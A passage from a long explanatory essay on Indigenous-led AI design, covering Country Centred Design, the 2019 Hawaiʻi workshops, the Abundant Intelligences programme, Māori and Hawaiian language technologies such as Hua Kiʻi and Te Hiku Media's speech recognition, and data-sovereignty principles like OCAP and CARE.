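| How can it run ethically? | How much electricity it uses, and often where that comes from | All the purposes of the customers who rent it |
| What happens at the end? | Who collects it from the first owner | Where its parts go after resale or export |

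Attempts to trace a metal often fail at the smelter, where ore from many mines is melted together. US law requires publicly listed manufacturers to report on the sources of their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because trade in these metals has financed armed groups in central Africa. Tantalum comes from coltan, the ore in Garcia's example. The reports often name only the smelters, and the law doesn't cover copper. A manufacturer that doesn't know which mines its metal came from can't announce the finished chip to the people who live beside them.

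Disposal is not much easier to trace. The Conversationalist cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world produced 62 million tons of electronic waste in 2022, of which formal schemes collected and recycled only 22 per cent. That rate covers all electronics, and large data centres may recycle a larger share than households do.

Anyone can ask whether a task justifies another chip, even without supply-chain data. Corey Stover also offers a test that a buyer can apply immediately. He advises against taking anything from the earth that can't grow back or otherwise be replaced in a reasonable time. Ore doesn't grow back as willows do, so a new graphics processor fails this test regardless of workers' wages, though a second-hand one might pass.

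### Abdilla's design method

Angie Abdilla's consultancy, Old Ways, New, developed Country Centred Design as an alternative to human-centred design, which puts people's needs before those of everything else. Country means the land as a living web of relations, and Abdilla's method treats it as an intelligent entity with its own needs. In CSIRO's *Indigenous techno ethics shaping the future through ethical tech design*, she contrasts this view with the belief that man has dominion over all things. According to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Professor Angie Abdilla*, her team has used the method for public and private clients over the past decade.

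Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Out of the Black Box*, describe its four cycles:

- Culture: the designers form relationships with the custodians of the land and work under their authority. They choose who sits at the table with regard to gender, age, language, education and locality.
- Research: they ask how Country and its people have solved similar problems over very long periods.
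- Strategy: they use what they have learned to decide on an approach.
- Technology: they write technical requirements only after successful tests with the communities where the project is based.

Abdilla's team doesn't assume what form the tool will take, so a client who wants an app may end up with something else. Kite also asks about need, but her procedure leads to a computer.

Abdilla helped organize the first Hawaiʻi workshop, yet she and her co-authors write that "Algorithms are not our kin". They argue that an automated system has no more agency than a toaster, which nobody calls unethical for burning the toast. In their view, the agency lies with the algorithm's creator, whose worldview shapes the algorithm. They also allow that some communities may accept some AIs as sentient, so they don't intend their position as a rule for everyone. Their method shows that a designer can follow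 protocols strictly while rejecting the idea of machine kin.

They also found the 2020 guidelines a good ethical start but not specific enough for software engineers, so they worked out a sequence from Indigenous ethics to standards, then to protocols and finally to code. One example came from a joke. In their kinship systems, people traditionally avoid speaking directly to their in-laws or exchanging goods with them. The group imagined a man who treats his smart fridge as a brother, and asked who would be to blame if it shared his yoghurt with his mother-in-law. This gave them the idea of a program that flags certain kinds of decision and waits for a qualified person to approve or reject them. They didn't build a prototype.

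The team tested a marriage rule in a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and combines them in pairs to produce the next generation. After a few generations, the candidates may become too alike to improve. The team hoped to prevent this by using the marriage system of a member who is Murri, from a group of peoples in Queensland and New South Wales, because it believed the system had kept small populations genetically healthy. The rules sort candidates into four groups. For instance, a male from group 1 pairs only with a female from group 4, and their offspring is either a male in group 4 or a female in group 2.

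Non-Indigenous programmers ran the first trial and left out death, so the population grew too large. They then kept the "fittest" candidates and discarded others, and several groups died out. They refilled these groups with random candidates, after which the results matched those of random selection. In a second trial, each group had its own territory and each candidate expired after three generations, but the programmers needed birth rates that would keep the population stable. The knowledge behind those rates belongs to women, but only a man was available to brief the programmers, and this trial also failed.

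Abdilla and colleagues conclude that the marriage rule doesn't work without the rest of the kinship system. They also insist on a "blackfella-in-the-loop", meaning the right Indigenous person with the right authority for the context. The trials are reasonable evidence that a designer can't take one custom out of a people's way of life and expect it to work alone. They are weaker evidence that a blackfella-in-the-loop is needed, because nobody ran the same test with Indigenous programmers in charge. Abdilla and colleagues had also predicted the failure and were looking for it. They end by doubting whether a comprehensive list of protocols is the right goal, and propose an ongoing process of engagement with Country.

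### Unknown communities and fast schedules

These methods assume that a builder knows which community to ask. Rules for Māori algorithmic sovereignty from the University of Waikato require free, prior and informed consent from any Māori community for both the development and the use of algorithms applied to it. A hospital with a tool for one district could meet this requirement. A company that trains a general chatbot on much of the internet can't list all the communities whose words it has used or whose members will use the product, and some may refuse after others have agreed. On a strict reading, each community could veto the use of the chatbot on its members. If the company asks only when it adapts the chatbot for a particular people, it will already have done most of the training.

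Even a known community may have nobody whose authority all its members accept. Whyte describes, in his history of the Anishinaabe seasonal round, how US settlers destroyed the institutions through which people made decisions together. A protocol that begins by consulting the proper elders is hardest to follow among the peoples whose institutions were damaged most.

Proper consultation also takes time. Abdilla's group spent about three months finding the right specialists for one project, and Kite's apprenticeship would take longer. Some founders see this as an advantage. In CityNews' *'Create change:' Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026), the Métis entrepreneur Shani Gwin describes working with elders and community members to train a model that detects misinformation and racism about Indigenous peoples. She says that being late can be good "because we can actually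 do this right". But delay may harm a community whose language has only a few elderly speakers. A company rushing to release its next model will probably skip the apprenticeship unless a law or a large customer requires it.

### Guidelines since 2020

The working group doesn't appear to have published a version 2. It chose the label "v.1" because it expected particular nations and communities to adapt the text, and some of the most detailed later work comes from one people, the Māori. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in data and AI from Ngāi Tahu and Ngāti Kahungunu, led the development of a specification for software developers. According to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026), the specification has 80 mandatory requirements that apply across a system's life and can be used to check the developer's work. It also classifies Māori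 data by how sacred it is, and the most sacred data must stay offline.

This is much closer to what Abdilla and colleagues thought engineers needed. By comparison, the New Zealand government's *Maori data and AI guidance for business*, on data.govt.nz, advises firms that suitable advisory groups "can help" them get the right authority. Taiuru has also written a framework that Waatea News (2026) describes as a way for Māori communities to judge whether an AI system fits tikanga.

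Under the specification, people are supposed to be able to withdraw their data and go elsewhere if a system proves racist against Māori. This may be hard to guarantee, because a company can delete the stored files, but a model trained on them may retain what it learned.

Other recent work develops the guideline on the extended stack. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (2025) draws on Indigenous frameworks to argue for consent and care at every stage of governing technology, rather than consultation afterwards. Mongabay (2026) reports on two studies that call for detailed community impact assessments before anyone deploys an AI project in Indigenous territories. Such an assessment could cover a data centre planned on a nation's land, but probably not the distant mine that supplied the metal.

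The newer documents also discuss enforcement. Abdilla and colleagues wrote in 2021 that external regulation isn't needed if the process aims at well-being. That may hold for a small group working under an elder's authority, but any company can claim to have that aim. Taiuru is more sceptical, saying that people talk about complying with Te Tiriti, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, but "no one really does it". His specification is at an early stage, and its requirements seem to bind only companies that choose to adopt it.

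## How the design workshops work

The working group wrote its guidelines after two workshops on Oʻahu in 2019. About 35 people met on 1 and 2 March to discuss AI, and thirteen of them returned to write from 26 May to 2 June. Lewis and Whaanga have since extended the approach into a six-year research programme.

The workshops were meant to create future imaginaries, visions of the future that a group uses to motivate change in the present. Lewis and colleagues argue that such visions help people find words for technologies that don't exist yet and try out different assumptions before anyone builds anything. On that view, a community that dislikes the current picture of AI needs to create its own.

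### The people in the room

Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones spent a year planning the March workshop. They looked for people with a professional interest in both Indigenous culture and advanced digital technology, and chose whom to invite by professional and community practice, gender, geography and career stage. Thirty-five people accepted, although the published list has 34 names. The participants came from Kanaka Maoli, Māori, Samoan, Cree, Lakota, Cherokee, Coquille, Cheyenne, Crow, Basque and several Aboriginal communities. They included engineers, scientists, policy experts, and keepers of languages and customary knowledge.

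The organizers also wanted plenty of artists, because many Indigenous peoples pass on knowledge through art and because artists are good at making imagined things visible. Two visual artists, Sergio Garzon and Kūpono Duncan, drew what they heard as people talked. The other participants then referred to the drawings in their discussions.

Most participants were Indigenous because the organizers wanted people to start from the concerns of their own communities, without first translating them for an imagined global public. The organizers knew that Indigenous people's views often disappear in international policy debates, and that outsiders pick out the parts of Indigenous thought that suit them. Lewis writes that many participants with experience of the technology industry found it a relief to ask their own questions, such as whether a device would still be there for their descendants seven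 generations from now. He was an organizer, so his account isn't independent evidence, but it is plausible, because people who must first explain why land matters have less time to discuss software.

The March workshop began at Ka Waiwai, a Hawaiian cultural centre in Honolulu, where Ty Tengan led the ʻawa ceremony with two assistants. The participants then introduced themselves, since many had never met. They spent the last session of the morning on how to protect the knowledge they were about to share. They agreed that the audio recordings would be for internal use and that everyone would review the position paper before publication, to keep out anything that should stay among them. They returned to the subject at the end of the day.

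This agreement applied data sovereignty to a single meeting, since the people who shared knowledge kept a say in how others used it. It also limits what outsiders can check. Without the recordings, they can't tell from the organizers' notes and the finished texts who proposed an idea or how strongly anyone objected to it.

### An object from 50 to 100 years ahead

In the afternoon, participants split into five groups for an exercise that Michelle Lee Brown, the Basque scholar, had written. She asked them to imagine a gathering of their community 50 to 100 years in the future, where people use some object or entity in their relations with particular AIs and algorithms. Each group had to decide what the object or entity was, what it was made of, how the community would engage with it, and how it was connected to their past and present.

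Brown's questions lead people away from the usual way of inventing a product. Because the setting is a gathering, they have to think about more than a single user. When asked what the object is made of, they have to consider land and mining from the start, and the question about the past makes it harder to propose a gadget with no connection to the community. Since the date is distant, nobody has to defend an idea against what companies can sell today.

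Brown's own contribution to the position paper, "Wriggling Through Muddy Waters", is an example of a full answer. She drew on coastal Basques' long relationship with eels to imagine the Txitxardin Lamia, an AI that is a biotechnological eel. This elder would live in a virtual reality environment. Students would learn the protocols for approaching it, and it would teach them more reciprocal ways of relating to the world.

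Lewis describes other ideas from the workshops without linking them to the exercise:

- Māori participants worried about how knowledge would reach their grandchildren, and imagined "holographic aunties" who would help people preserve it and pass it on. Garzon drew them.
- Coquille participants discussed combining AI with blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, to help the tribe decide how to distribute its resources.
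- Hawaiian participants described making a fishing net, in which each step calls for permission and thanks, as a model for making hardware and software.

Answering Brown's question requires a group to accept that its community will be using AI in 50 to 100 years, which is a serious limitation of the exercise. The workshop's main question is what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI. "None" is a possible answer, but a group that wanted that future would have had to reject the exercise. A facilitator could easily fix this by asking one group to describe how its community had kept AI out.

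### From two dozen notes to five themes

Participants then compared their results and discussed why each was interested in AI, a question the organizers had sent out beforehand. The notes from that afternoon contain about two dozen points, and some are hard to reconcile. One is that thanking a system is the same as thanking a relative, another is that AI is a medium, like painting or dance, and a third is the fear that elders may end up talking only to nonhuman surrogates.

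The group sorted the notes into seven clusters: ethics, the purpose of protocols, the assumptions about the world that developers build into a system, access and power, governance, prototypes, and a list of roles under the heading "AI as…". The next morning, at a University of Hawaiʻi laboratory, Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani taught everyone the chant E Hō Mai, and they chanted together to clear their minds. Seven small groups then reduced the clusters to five themes:

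- Hardware and software sovereignty: communities control the AI systems they use, so that they can trust them.
- How to build anything ethically: developers build systems that reflect Indigenous ideas of kinship with nonhuman beings.
- Language, landscape and culture: AI helps people care for a territory and doesn't help them exploit it.
- Art practice as value practice: artists show developers what Indigenous values could mean in a working system.
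- AI as skabe: AI is a helper, and people and AI support each other.

The last theme changed as people summarized it. "Skabe" is short for *oskabewis*, an Anishinaabe word for someone who helps at a ceremony. The first notes describe this helper as unobtrusive but respected by the community. In the clusters, the idea became "AI as a helper: revitalization and preservation", which could describe almost any language app. The next day's version used the Anishinaabe word again, along with "reciprocity and gratitude".

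In the published introduction, the working group explains skabe as a middle ground between *Blade Runner*, where AI is a slave, and *Terminator*, where it is a tyrant. Most readers will understand this immediately, but they will learn mainly what a skabe is not, and the explanation leaves out the ceremony, where the human helper earns respect. Lewis preserves more of the original idea in his own essay, where he reports that participants also discussed what people would owe such a helper in return, though he doesn't list those obligations.

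Two larger clusters also did not become themes of their own. Access and power was the longest cluster, with eleven points, and governance had ten. Their points included who should educate companies and the public, whether Haudenosaunee consensus could be a model for decisions, and whether rules for AI should be legally binding. Some of this material was kept under sovereignty. The working group returned to governance and data in its guidelines but did not answer the question about binding law.

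The second workshop was a residency in two private houses in the Kahala area of Honolulu. One group built a prototype of Hua Kiʻi, a language app, another wrote stories and essays about imagined AIs, and a third wrote the background chapters and organized the paper. The groups met at the end of most days to report progress, and left with rough drafts of most of the paper.

Abdilla helped organize the March workshop but isn't on the list for the residency. She and her team later published the clearest rejection of machine kinship by any of the founders. The position paper doesn't include that view, though it contains many others.

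### Abundant Intelligences

Many workshop participants helped write the proposal for the larger programme, Abundant Intelligences, and then joined its research team, according to OCAD University in Toronto. The programme began on 1 March 2023 and has funding until 28 February 2029. Lewis and Whaanga direct it, and they divide the work into three "axes":

- Integrations, the focus of the first two years, looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the methods of AI researchers.
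- Imaginaries, the focus of years three and four, repeats the 2019 kind of workshop in different communities. Participants then turn the results into speculative designs, which are designs for things that don't exist yet.
- Intelligences, the focus of the last two years, applies Indigenous ideas to technical problems and produces prototypes. The problems concern language, storytelling, care for the environment, how several AI agents interact, and how people's social surroundings affect their learning.

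All three axes run throughout, but under this timetable the main technical stage doesn't start until March 2027.

The programme's local pods do most of the research. Lewis explains why in *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in The Eastern Door, the newspaper of the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, near Montreal. He says it is easy for researchers to claim that they will collaborate with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it", so he wanted most of the research to take place close to the communities concerned.

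Lewis and colleagues describe four pods and hope for at least six. The pod at the universities of Lethbridge and Western Ontario works with Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories and has an advisory board from each people. It plans to use the resulting AI to animate virtual environments containing places that matter to both peoples. The Hawaiian pod works on soil. Kite's centre at Bard College hosts a Lakota pod that studies dreams, song and geometric art, and makes wearable technology.

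In Aotearoa, researchers visit marae, the communal meeting places of Māori tribes, for long discussions about how AI could serve kinship groups. Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori university, names the scholars Linda Tuhiwai Smith and Pou Temara as contributors.

The programme's main grant is 23 million Canadian dollars, or about 17 million US dollars (University of Hawaiʻi, 2023), so some reports put it at almost 23 million dollars and others at 17 million. Ordonio's *UH gets $17M to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* gives the lower figure without naming the currency. It also reports that a team at the University of Hawaiʻi is getting the grant, which actually supports the whole international programme.

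The money comes from a Canadian government fund for large, risky research projects. *New Frontiers in Research Funding*, a page about the competition, says these grants range from 12 to 24 million Canadian dollars over six years, so the programme received nearly the maximum. *Indigenous-Led AI*, from SSHRC, Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities, describes the programme as one of six large projects the fund supports. The MacArthur Foundation's grant listing, *Concordia University*, records a separate award of 500,000 dollars in 2023.

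The programme depends on long relationships, but its main grant can't be renewed. In 2029 the pods will have to find other money or leave communities with tools that nobody is paid to maintain.

### One idea through the six phases

Each project is supposed to go through six phases, which may overlap in practice: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. The Hawaiian pod's soil project is a good example because it began with Arista's pun on *ʻāina* (land). Lewis and colleagues complain that existing AI tools for farmers focus on increasing yields. The pod wants a tool that bases its advice on both soil science and Hawaiian knowledge of how landscapes have changed and how their parts are related. The table shows how such a project might proceed and what meaning might be lost in the process.

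| Phase | What people might do | Meaning at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Growers and knowledge holders explain what healthy land is, while scientists and programmers listen | Knowledge that speakers keep private or can show only by working in a field |
| Imagine | Growers, artists and engineers picture a tool, such as one that advises resting a field | Hopes that no device could fulfil |
| Formalize | The team turns key ideas and relationships into a form a computer can process | Duties, context and disagreements |
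| Develop | Engineers build data sets and models | Practices with few written records, next to thousands of soil readings |
| Implement | Growers test a prototype and correct it | Mistakes the testers don't notice or are too polite to mention |
| Integrate | Growers use the tool in their daily work | The habit of asking an elder or looking at the land first |

The greatest risk comes at the "formalize" step. A programmer can record how much carbon and water the soil holds, but *aloha ʻāina*, which Lewis and colleagues translate as reverence for a living landscape, has no unit of measurement. The team could choose a substitute, such as the hours people spend tending a field. People who revere a field may well spend more time there, but those hours can also rise without reverence, so a tool designed to increase them might recommend pointless work.

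Arista's standard of pono joins the health of land and people. If a programmer scored them separately and averaged the results, a large harvest could offset a dying stream. Differences between places could also disappear. If growers in two valleys plant differently and the database allows only one correct method, someone has to choose which to record, and the growers may never find out.

Some things can be formalized without losing much. Software enforces permissions well, so a rule that only one family may open a certain record could work better in a database than on a shelf. The team could also choose not to formalize everything. For example, the tool could show a grower the soil readings and the name of someone to ask about the rest.

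The third phase of Lewis and colleagues' programme translates Indigenous knowledge into "structured formats". This is awkward because they criticize engineers for preferring ways of thinking that are easy to compute, and value Indigenous knowledge because it retains the complexity of lived experience. Their safeguards are to work closely with knowledge holders, philosophers and artists, and to let communities specify how others may use their knowledge. They say the programme's most significant risk is that combining the two kinds of knowledge may prove too difficult, or may not improve AI in the way they hope.

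A mistake at this stage is also hard to correct later. A grower who tests the tool during "implement" can see when its advice about a field is wrong, but is less likely to notice that a duty is missing from the database, because the duty will never appear in the tool's advice.

### Slow beginnings and a public gathering

The programme took longer to start than its timetable suggests. Its second annual meeting was a two-week journey through Aotearoa with Māori hosts. Afterwards, Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year hiring staff and writing policies, which he called "putting the plumbing in place". Six people worked in Montreal at the time, and he expected to have ten within months. He described expanding the project as one of the most challenging things he had ever done.

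In November 2025, Lewis became the first person at Concordia to win SSHRC's $50,000 prize for collaborative research, according to Education News Canada's *Design and Computation Arts prof Jason Edward Lewis wins SSHRC Impact Award* (2025).

On 16 and 17 July 2026, Abundant Intelligences and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, hosted the second Indigenous AI Gathering. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers, over 230 people in the room and over 600 watching online. Elder Deborah Delisle opened the event, and Evan Solomon, a Canadian government minister, spoke. Participants kept returning to how AI affects people's relations with each other, their lands and future generations; to data sovereignty, including the need for computing infrastructure that Indigenous people own; and to the protection of languages and cultures.

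All three subjects had come up in 2019, when participants kept their recordings private so that they could speak freely among themselves. The organizers of the later gathering streamed it publicly. A public event can reach many more people and put pressure on a minister, but it's a poor place to discuss knowledge that a community may not want to share.

The gathering also concluded a seven-week course, Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, in which participants design AI projects to benefit Indigenous communities. A jury chose two winners. LandLens would help Indigenous nations assess proposed developments by making decades of data on the combined effects of earlier projects easier to use. SAI Cheese for Health would give people personal advice on looking after their teeth and collect health data to benefit Indigenous communities. Seven weeks is much shorter than the apprenticeship Kite describes.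 A team that already knows the community may manage with less time, but a course this short is better suited to producing a promising proposal than to finding out whether a community wants it.

### Whom the participants can speak for

Members of the 2019 working group wrote that none of them spoke for their communities, and that "many, many voices were not present". They list communities in Aotearoa, Australia, North America, the Pacific and the Basque Country, but none in Latin America, Africa, Asia or the Arctic. Abundant Intelligences has members from 16 Indigenous communities and has added Africa to the regions represented.

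Profession probably affected the discussion as much as geography. The organizers invited people who worked with digital technology and wanted to talk about the future of AI. Such people are more likely than their neighbours to think that their communities should build AI. Others doubt it, including Pechawis's dinner guests and the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who rejected an "AI Elder".

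Lewis told The Eastern Door that he knows not every Indigenous person agrees with engaging with AI. He argues that "AI is going to happen", and that Indigenous people will suffer more if they leave its design to others. He may be right, but someone who doesn't want to engage could reply that taking part gives the industry data and a good reputation. Organizers who choose participants for their interest in AI will rarely hear that reply argued forcefully.

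When the grant was announced, the University of Hawaiʻi counted 37 researchers and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organizations. On the programme's website, Lewis and colleagues list 48 people from 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organizations. The two counts may use different definitions. If they don't, the team has gained academic partners and lost a third of its community partners, a shift the pods were meant to prevent.

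Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the workshops. The available accounts come from organizers, hosts, universities and funders, and the main article on Abundant Intelligences grew out of its successful grant application. Attendance figures show that people are interested, and a prize shows that a jury admired the collaboration. The workshops helped bring about a 23-million-dollar programme, which is some evidence that a shared vision of the future can change the present. But the funding shows that the vision persuaded a funding panel, not whether it has helped any community.

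Evaluators could test some of the claims fairly easily. They could show the five themes to people from the same communities who hadn't attended, and ask whether the themes matched their priorities. They could give Brown's exercise to groups with and without an Indigenous majority and compare the answers. For the soil project, they could ask growers who had no part in the design to compare the finished tool with an ordinary one.

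Invited professionals don't need a mandate from their nations to propose ideas for AI systems, and a small group of experts may come up with better designs than a large public meeting. But no participant could consent on behalf of a nation to the use of its language or land, and the working group wrote that its paper was no substitute for a relationship with a specific community. Even so, a government official with a deadline may find it much easier to cite the paper than to consult dozens of nations.

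## What has been built, and who controls the data

The 2019 residency in Honolulu produced one working program, Hua Kiʻi, a phone app that names photographed objects in Hawaiian. Speech recognition has gone further, mainly because Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, spent years gathering recordings and correcting its software. Both teams used existing AI software but changed who owned the data and who decided when the results were good enough.

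### Hua Kiʻi

Six people built Hua Kiʻi in one week. Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, a Native Hawaiian musician and graduate student, supplied the Hawaiian. Joel Davison, a Gadigal and Dunghutti engineer from Sydney, designed the screens, the Māori data scientist Caleb Moses assembled the dictionary, and Michael Running Wolf connected the parts. Caroline Running Wolf, who is Crow, managed the project. Their essays in the position paper that Lewis edited describe how the app works:

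1. The user opens a web page on a phone and photographs an object.
2. A server runs the photo through MobileNet, a small neural network that had learned 90 categories of object from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs.
3. The network returns an English word, such as "backpack".
4. The program finds that word in a table and shows the Hawaiian word beside it.

The team chose the 90-word network over one with a 1,000-word vocabulary. The larger one could label a dog by breed but not simply as "dog", and nobody had time to translate all the breeds. Moses wrote a program that copied matching entries from the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo's online dictionary. Arista and Nāhuewai then corrected its mistakes and filled the gaps.

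Some English words had no easy match in Hawaiian. There was no word for "ski", so someone would have to invent one. When the two experts disagreed about "backpack", they asked on social media. Speakers on Maui and Hawaiʻi island preferred one set of terms and those on Oʻahu and Kauaʻi preferred another, so a table with one Hawaiian word for each English word can't include both.

Arista traces part of the trouble to the dictionaries. Hawaiian had several, but none was written entirely in Hawaiian, so learners always had to look up a word's meaning through another language. She doesn't blame the compilers. Mary Kawena Pukui, the Hawaiian scholar who did much of the work on the last generation of dictionaries, warned that a person could know all the grammar and still miss words "sweetly spoken and sourly meant". Colonization had broken the older way of learning, in which people listened, repeated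 and remembered, and dictionaries only partly replace it.

The borrowed network caused a larger problem, because its makers had already decided which objects were worth recognizing. It could recognize fire hydrants but not an *ʻapu*, a vessel made from half a coconut. The team wanted to train its own network on objects that matter to Hawaiians but lacked the photographs and time. The team admitted that it had built an English app with "a veneer of Hawaiian".

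A later web version, *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, came with instructions for replacing the Hawaiian words with words from another language. This makes the app easy to adapt, but every copy keeps the same 90 categories. The team learned that a Māori app, Kupu, already used a similar method. They reported no test of Hua Kiʻi's accuracy or of what learners gained from it, so the app is evidence that a small team can assemble a language tool quickly, but there is little evidence of how well such a tool teaches.

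### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a charity in Kaitāia in the far north of Aotearoa, belongs to five *iwi* (tribes). It has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and wants to transcribe them, especially the speech of elders who grew up with the Māori language.

Te Hiku's staff began by explaining the project to those elders, winning their support and asking them to read phrases aloud at the station, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article by NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. The elders alone couldn't supply enough speech, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. In *Indigenous ASR* (2020), Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's Native Hawaiian engineer, and Peter-Lucas Jones, its chief executive, put the result at more than 300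 hours of speech.

Having speakers read from a prompt saves a lot of transcription because the text already exists. The University of Hawaiʻi (2025) estimates that an hour of Hawaiian speech takes about 30 hours to transcribe by hand. At that rate, 300 hours of free conversation would have taken about 9,000 hours to transcribe.

Engineers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent while its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also replaced its first design, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, with the newer Conformer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added recordings.

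Te Hiku measured these rates on its own test set, which makes comparison with other companies difficult. Scoop (2024) reports that Te Hiku's tools transcribe Māori, correct pronunciation and turn text into speech with 92 per cent accuracy, "making it the best in the world". One percentage can't describe accuracy on three different tasks, and the claim needs an independent test.

A fault that the team found and repaired is better evidence for Te Hiku's approach. One version of the model dropped the second speaker's words when an interview switched speakers. Language specialists made a 60-minute test from radio news, and engineers joined recordings of different people to give the model more examples of these switches. The error rate fell, but the specialists noticed a new error. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*.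 Earlier versions had still written the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

Te Hiku withheld the model, even though its score had improved. The engineers suspected that the 930 hours of English recordings they had added caused the spelling problem, since English speakers say "h" where they write it. They added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, with many regional voices, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. The spelling recovered and the error rate fell further.

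Word error rate counts every mistake equally, so a company that relied on it alone could have released a model that misrepresented the speech of the tribes it was for. The specialists accepted another fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense, because the result was still grammatical. A historian using the archive might have ranked the faults differently, but someone has to rank them. At Te Hiku, people who speak the language can stop a release.

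Te Hiku now offers Kaituhi, a transcription service, and Rongo, a pronunciation app. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* describes a government investment in Papa Reo, the wider platform. In September 2024 the national broadcaster RNZ agreed to share old recordings. The conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) prohibit financial gain from the recordings and any reuse the parties have not agreed to. They also call for a review of whether the tools have become better at handling dialect and names no longer in use.

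The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku uses only material that people contributed with full consent, and that its archive holds around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. The archive, the campaign, the English recordings and the artificial speech total less than 3,000 hours. Leoni and colleagues don't break down the 5,000 hours or name the source of the English recordings, so an outsider can't check whether all the material was contributed with consent.

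Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes how researchers Keegan and Eng made a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings. Developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. Keegan and Eng adapted an existing set of Māori pronunciation rules and compared three open-source designs. The best, Piper, can run offline on a single computer, so a community could use it without sending anyone's voice to a company.

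### Hawaiian speech recognition

ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a co-organizer of the first workshop, and his colleagues started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which had received no Hawaiian text in training. In their paper, *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, 2024), they take the proverb in the title, which means "don't waste food", as advice to use all the data available. Hawaiian has only dozens of hours of transcribed audio but millions of pages of newspapers.

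They trained a small language model on about 1.5 million words of modern Hawaiian, which they used with permission. It learned to predict the next letter, and so to judge how much a string of letters resembles Hawaiian. Whisper proposes several transcripts of each clip, and the program scores them with both models:

score = α log P_LM(Y) + (1 − α) log P_ASR(Y | X)

Here X is the sound and Y a possible transcript. P_ASR is the probability Whisper assigns to the transcript given the sound, and P_LM is the probability the Hawaiian model assigns to it as text. α sets the weight of the Hawaiian model. With α at zero, Whisper alone got about 22 per cent of words wrong. With α at 0.25, the error rate was about 20 per cent.

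The test set had only 57 clips, containing 1,120 words and less than eight minutes of speech. Chaparala and colleagues measured the gain at one to two percentage points, or roughly 11 to 22 words. They found it statistically significant across three runs of the program on the same clips. This shows that the gain wasn't due to the program's random choices, but not that it would appear with other speakers. They also used those clips to find the best α, which may exaggerate the gain.

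Whisper's remaining errors tend to involve sound distinctions that English speakers don't use to tell words apart. It often missed the *ʻokina*, a catch in the throat that counts as a consonant in Hawaiian, and failed to separate long vowels from short ones. Chaparala and colleagues expect that further training on transcribed Hawaiian would correct many of these mistakes.

The Lauleo project is collecting recordings of spoken Hawaiian. Te Hiku provides the technology, and its partners include the Hawaiian language college at Hilo and the organizations Awaiaulu and Kanaeokana. Volunteers read words and phrases into an app, and UH Hilo (2025) advertised cash prizes for a competition from 23 February to 2 March 2025. Most of the audio came from that competition, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025). Lauleo doesn't appear to have published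 an error rate.

Its choice of speakers may matter as much as the number of hours. In 2020 Arista cited an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers remained and wrote that immersion-school Hawaiian differs markedly from theirs. If most volunteers learned Hawaiian at school, the software may do worst on recordings of elders, which people most want to transcribe. A separate test on native speakers would show whether it does.

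### What differs from ordinary AI

All the systems with published results use ordinary architectures. MobileNet, Conformer, Whisper and Piper work the same way in projects unrelated to Indigenous languages. The closest thing to a new algorithm was the marriage rule that Abdilla's team tried unsuccessfully.

Hua Kiʻi differs in purpose and process. Arista and Nāhuewai were used to approving nearly finished products as consultants, but here they helped choose the project and shared in every stage. Te Hiku also differs in ownership, since a body belonging to five tribes holds the data and the models. The Whisper experiment differs least because it depended on a model that OpenAI had designed and trained, though its authors include Hawaiian researchers and language experts, and they had permission for their texts.

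The Hawaiian soil project might eventually require a different design, but it doesn't appear to have released a tool, data set or test result yet. The idea that Indigenous knowledge can lead to a different kind of AI therefore remains untested, though there is already fairly good evidence that it can change how people build and govern ordinary AI.

### CARE, OCAP and guardianship

First Nations in Canada set out an early version of Indigenous data sovereignty called OCAP, short for ownership, control, access and possession. Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator, describes it as an area of data management outside the Crown's jurisdiction. For recordings of elders, ownership means the recordings belong to the nation collectively. Control gives the nation a say at every stage, from collection to disposal. Access lets its members reach the recordings wherever they are held, and possession means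 the nation physically keeps them.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which has since issued a communiqué on AI, published the CARE principles in 2019 for Indigenous peoples in general. It wrote them to accompany the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can be perfectly FAIR and still serve everyone except the people they came from. CARE adds four requirements:

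- Collective benefit: the people the data concern should gain from their use.
- Authority to control: those people decide how others use the data.
- Responsibility: users of the data must show how they support the people's self-determination.
- Ethics: the people's rights and well-being come first throughout the data's life, including in future uses.

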